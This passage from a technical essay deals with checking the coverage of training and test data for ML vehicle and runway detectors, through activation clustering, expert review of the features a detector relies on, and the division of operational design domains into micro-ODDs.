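A developer can measure coverage of learned features as well as named conditions. A program runs every image through a network, records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, groups similar lists and counts the images in each group. A group with test failures but few training images may correspond to a condition nobody thought to name, such as wet cobblestones.

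This method can also miss gaps in the dataset. If the network produces almost the same list of numbers for the dark side of a car as for an empty road, thousands of images of empty roads will make that region look full, even if the dataset contains no dark cars. Counting the images in the cells for side views at night would reveal the gap. The main argument for using both measures is that they fail in different ways.

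The rotated-digit experiment by Cody and colleagues provides some support, since their human-defined variables predicted errors only when combined with a variable taken from a second network. EASA also warns that checking only parameters such as altitude, time of day and brightness "might be too shallow" for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It says that methods that work on the images themselves may be necessary.

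Cappi and colleagues suggest that experts examine which features a model relies on. When their detector finds a runway, explanation tools can indicate which parts of the image it used, and the experts can judge whether those parts should matter. If the detector mistakes a motorway for a runway, the experts can record the features that should have ruled it out, such as cars or a central barrier. The designer can then make those features a requirement for the dataset and add images that contain them.

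Ryan and McDermid are right that full cells don't prove a network safe. Their argument is a weaker reason to stop filling empty cells, since a missing condition is the easiest kind of gap to find. It is strongest once every cell is full and the network passes in all of them, when searching for failures inside the cells will probably reveal more than adding another thousand images to each.

### Dividing the ODD into micro-ODDs

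A large ODD makes this harder, because one argument has to cover everything from motorways at noon to unlit junctions at night. Schäfer and Cichon proposed in 2025 to divide it into "micro-ODDs". As Stefani and colleagues summarise it, a developer argues for completeness in each small domain and builds up to the whole ODD, using generic volumes to represent objects instead of listing every possible one. *Data-centric ODD Characterization for ML-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) had already used the term, discussing micro-ODDs that developers could tie to particular validation tests.

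For the vehicle detector, "motorway at night" and "unlit junction at night" could be separate micro-ODDs, each with its own variables, test images and acceptable miss rate. The developer could then approve the detector for motorways at night but not for unlit junctions, instead of excluding all night driving. Adding junction data would also leave the motorway evidence valid, as long as the developer didn't retrain the shared model.

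Path-planning software may need only a generic volume, such as a box 4.5 m long blocking the lane. A camera detector also depends on the object's paint, reflections and lamps, so its dataset would still need those as nuisance variables.

Small domains also create more boundaries, and the vehicle has to recognise each one in time. If a night-time route has ten stretches and each has an independent 90% chance of being in an approved micro-ODD, the vehicle can complete about 35% of such routes (0.9¹⁰) without handing over control. A developer choosing where to add data should therefore consider where the unapproved stretches are on the map as well as the miss rates, because one unapproved junction can force a handover on an otherwise approved route.
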